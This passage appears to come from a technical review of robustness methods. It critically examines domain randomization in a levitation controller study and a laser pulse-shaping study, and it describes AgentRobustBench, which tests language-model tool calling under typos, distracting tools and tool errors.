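| Simulation, 100 random systems | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, 256 extreme systems | 3.60 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Test bench, 5 mm gap | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Test bench, 7.5 mm gap | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The extreme systems combine the highest and lowest values of every parameter. DR had a lower average error on them than the nominal controller, but the table doesn't give the largest error. Yonezawa and colleagues show two of the 256 systems in detail. DR had the lower error in one (1.36 against 3.38) and the higher error in the other (2.60 against 1.49), so it was not reliably safer even within the training ranges.

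In the bench test, DR's error was about 50% higher than the nominal controller's. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that effects missing from the simulator caused this, such as extra friction in the motor and springs that don't respond linearly. The DR controller settled slightly away from its target, which is what unmodeled friction would cause. They also think that the wide randomization left the agent too little practice with each source of uncertainty.

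The second explanation may be enough. DR's error was 47% higher than the nominal controller's on random systems in simulation, where nothing was missing from the model. The bench was probably closer to the random systems than to the extreme ones, since only the gap and the target profile changed between the two bench tests. DR might have done relatively better with a much heavier vehicle body.

The combined controller had the lowest error on the bench, but its error was only 11% lower than the nominal controller's with the smaller gap and 2% lower with the larger one. No TD3 agent trained on the nominal system alone, so the study can't show how much randomized data improves TD3.

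Yonezawa and colleagues also offer a stability result that could apply outside the training ranges. They treat everything the nominal model omits as a disturbance of size at most $\bar\Delta$, and they cap the learned action at $\bar u$. The combined system's state then eventually stays within a distance of its resting point proportional to

$$c_w\bar w+c_u\bar u+c_\Delta\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar w$ limits the external signals and the constants depend on the nominal design. Unmodeled friction can satisfy these assumptions even though the simulator never included it. A wrong mass is harder to cover, because the resulting error grows with the motion itself and has a fixed limit only if the motion does too. The proof assumes such a limit, although keeping the motion bounded is much of what a stability result is for.

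In *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026), the same group tries to make wide randomization easier to learn. Training starts with the nominal system, then adds varied masses, varied damping, a fixed gap and finally a varied gap. A penalty discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most at earlier stages. The tests are in simulation, so they don't address effects the simulator omits.

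### Choosing the range for a laser

A high-power laser is most intense when its pulse is as short as possible. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning*, Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni (2025) trained agents in simulation to shorten the pulse by adjusting three settings that shift its frequencies relative to one another. The agents' main input was an image of the pulse.

The uncertain parameter was the B-integral $B$, which measures the nonlinear distortion a pulse picks up during amplification. Laser specialists estimated it at about 2, but it is hard to measure and changes over time. The first three agents in the table use ordinary SAC. The last two use a version whose critic also receives $B$ and whose policy receives the last five states. Each score is the peak intensity as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, averaged over ten test episodes.

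| Training values of $B$ | Agent | $B=1.68$ | $B=2.08$ | $B=2.87$ | Lowest episode at $B=2.87$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | SAC | 86.2 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | SAC | 82.4 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 71.2 |
| 1 to 3 | SAC | 85.8 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 74.9 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | SAC with extra inputs | 88.7 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 to 3.5, DORAEMON | SAC with extra inputs | 86.0 | 85.1 | 79.3 | 75.0 |

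Every agent has its lowest average at $B=2.87$, the worst case among the three tested values. With ordinary SAC, training on the wide range did no better at that value than training on $B=2$ alone, and training on the narrow range did slightly worse. The extra inputs raised the narrow-range agent's average by between 2 and 6 points at all three values.

The test value, 2.87, is outside the narrow training range but inside DORAEMON's. With the extra inputs, the two agents had the same average at that value, so leaving it out of training did not visibly hurt performance. That may be because the narrow range stopped only a little short of it.

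Capuano and colleagues conclude that wide uniform ranges hurt performance and that DORAEMON copes best with strong distortion. The averages for ordinary SAC contradict the first claim, since the wide range beat the narrow one at all three values. The second claim rests on DORAEMON reaching 80% intensity in four of ten episodes at $B=2.87$, versus two for the narrow range. The published success rates also contain an error. At $B=1.68$, the wide-range SAC agent is listed as reaching 80% in only half of its episodes, although its lowest score was 83.4%.

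DORAEMON had little chance to adapt its range here because Capuano and colleagues counted reaching 65% intensity as success, and every test episode in their tables exceeded that. The training distribution spread over the whole interval after a few updates, so for most of training DORAEMON was nearly the same as uniform domain randomization from 1 to 3.5.

### Language models that call tools

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, which are programs that do things like check a bank balance or add a calendar entry. The model receives a request and a list of tools with descriptions, and it has to output the right tool's name and inputs. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 such tasks from existing benchmarks and perturbed them in 22 ways, based on reported software failures and published studies. They sort the perturbations into four groups:

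- **Observation:** typos in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions.
- **Action:** distracting tools, such as a duplicate with the same name and the wrong inputs.
- **Reward:** names and descriptions that mislead the model about which tool is cheaper or faster.
- **Transition:** an error in response to the first tool call, such as a timeout or a rejected login, after which the model has to try again.

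The clean tasks serve as the nominal environment. Transition errors are the closest equivalent to changing a robot's physics, because they change the result of an action.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for models that all start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The clean-trained model comes from ToolRL, a public reinforcement learning recipe that uses 4,000 clean examples. Zhou and colleagues kept the recipe but replaced the examples with perturbed ones from the first three groups. They also trained a mixed version on about half clean and half perturbed examples. They left Transition errors out of training, partly to see whether robustness would transfer.

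| Test | Before training | Clean training | Mixed training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| All perturbed tasks | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Observation | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Action | 41.3 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Reward | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| Transition | 37.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Worst single kind | 4.2 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

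Perturbed training raised average accuracy on perturbed tasks by about 6 points over clean training, without visibly lowering accuracy on clean tasks. The gain came from the Reward and Transition groups. Typos and rewordings never lowered accuracy much, and distracting tools were as harmful after perturbed training as after clean training.

The main results are averages, but Zhou and colleagues also list the accuracy for each kind of perturbation. Perturbed training nearly doubled accuracy on the kind with the lowest accuracy, shown in the last row, but the model still failed on 88% of those tasks.

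However, the scoring of that kind of task is questionable. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls the tool "country_info.capital". The benchmark marks this wrong because the perturbation added a tool named "cou_info.cap" and made it the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues say the tool's description identifies it, but a model trained on such examples might just learn to prefer abbreviated names. Some of the gain on Reward tasks could therefore reflect the benchmark's conventions rather than better judgment.

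A separate experiment tested transfer to the Reward group. Training on Observation and Action perturbations alone raised accuracy on Reward tasks from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included Reward perturbations raised it to 30.3%. The other kinds of perturbation therefore produced a little over a third of the gain, and the rest required Reward examples.

The transfer to Transition errors looks larger. Perturbed training closed 27% of the clean-trained model's Transition gap, which Zhou and colleagues define as accuracy on clean tasks minus accuracy on perturbed ones. They attribute the improvement to persistence. After an error, the clean-trained model often replied with text instead of making another call, and this accounted for 47% of its failures. After perturbed training, that share fell to 34%, and total failures fell from 808 to 702.

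Clean training made the model worse at recovering from errors. Accuracy on Transition tasks fell from 37.1% before training to 32.3% after clean training. With perturbed training it was 41.2%, which is 9 points above the clean-trained model but only 4 above the original. When a tool rejected a call because of too many requests, accuracy was 19.1% before training, 7.0% after clean training and 19.1% after perturbed training, so for that error perturbed training prevented a loss but added no robustness.

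The error margins reflect the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs, and the comparison uses one trained model per condition.

The standard Transition test is also mild, because only the first call fails. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not report results on this harder test for the perturbation-trained model, so it is unclear whether its persistence helps when a tool keeps failing.
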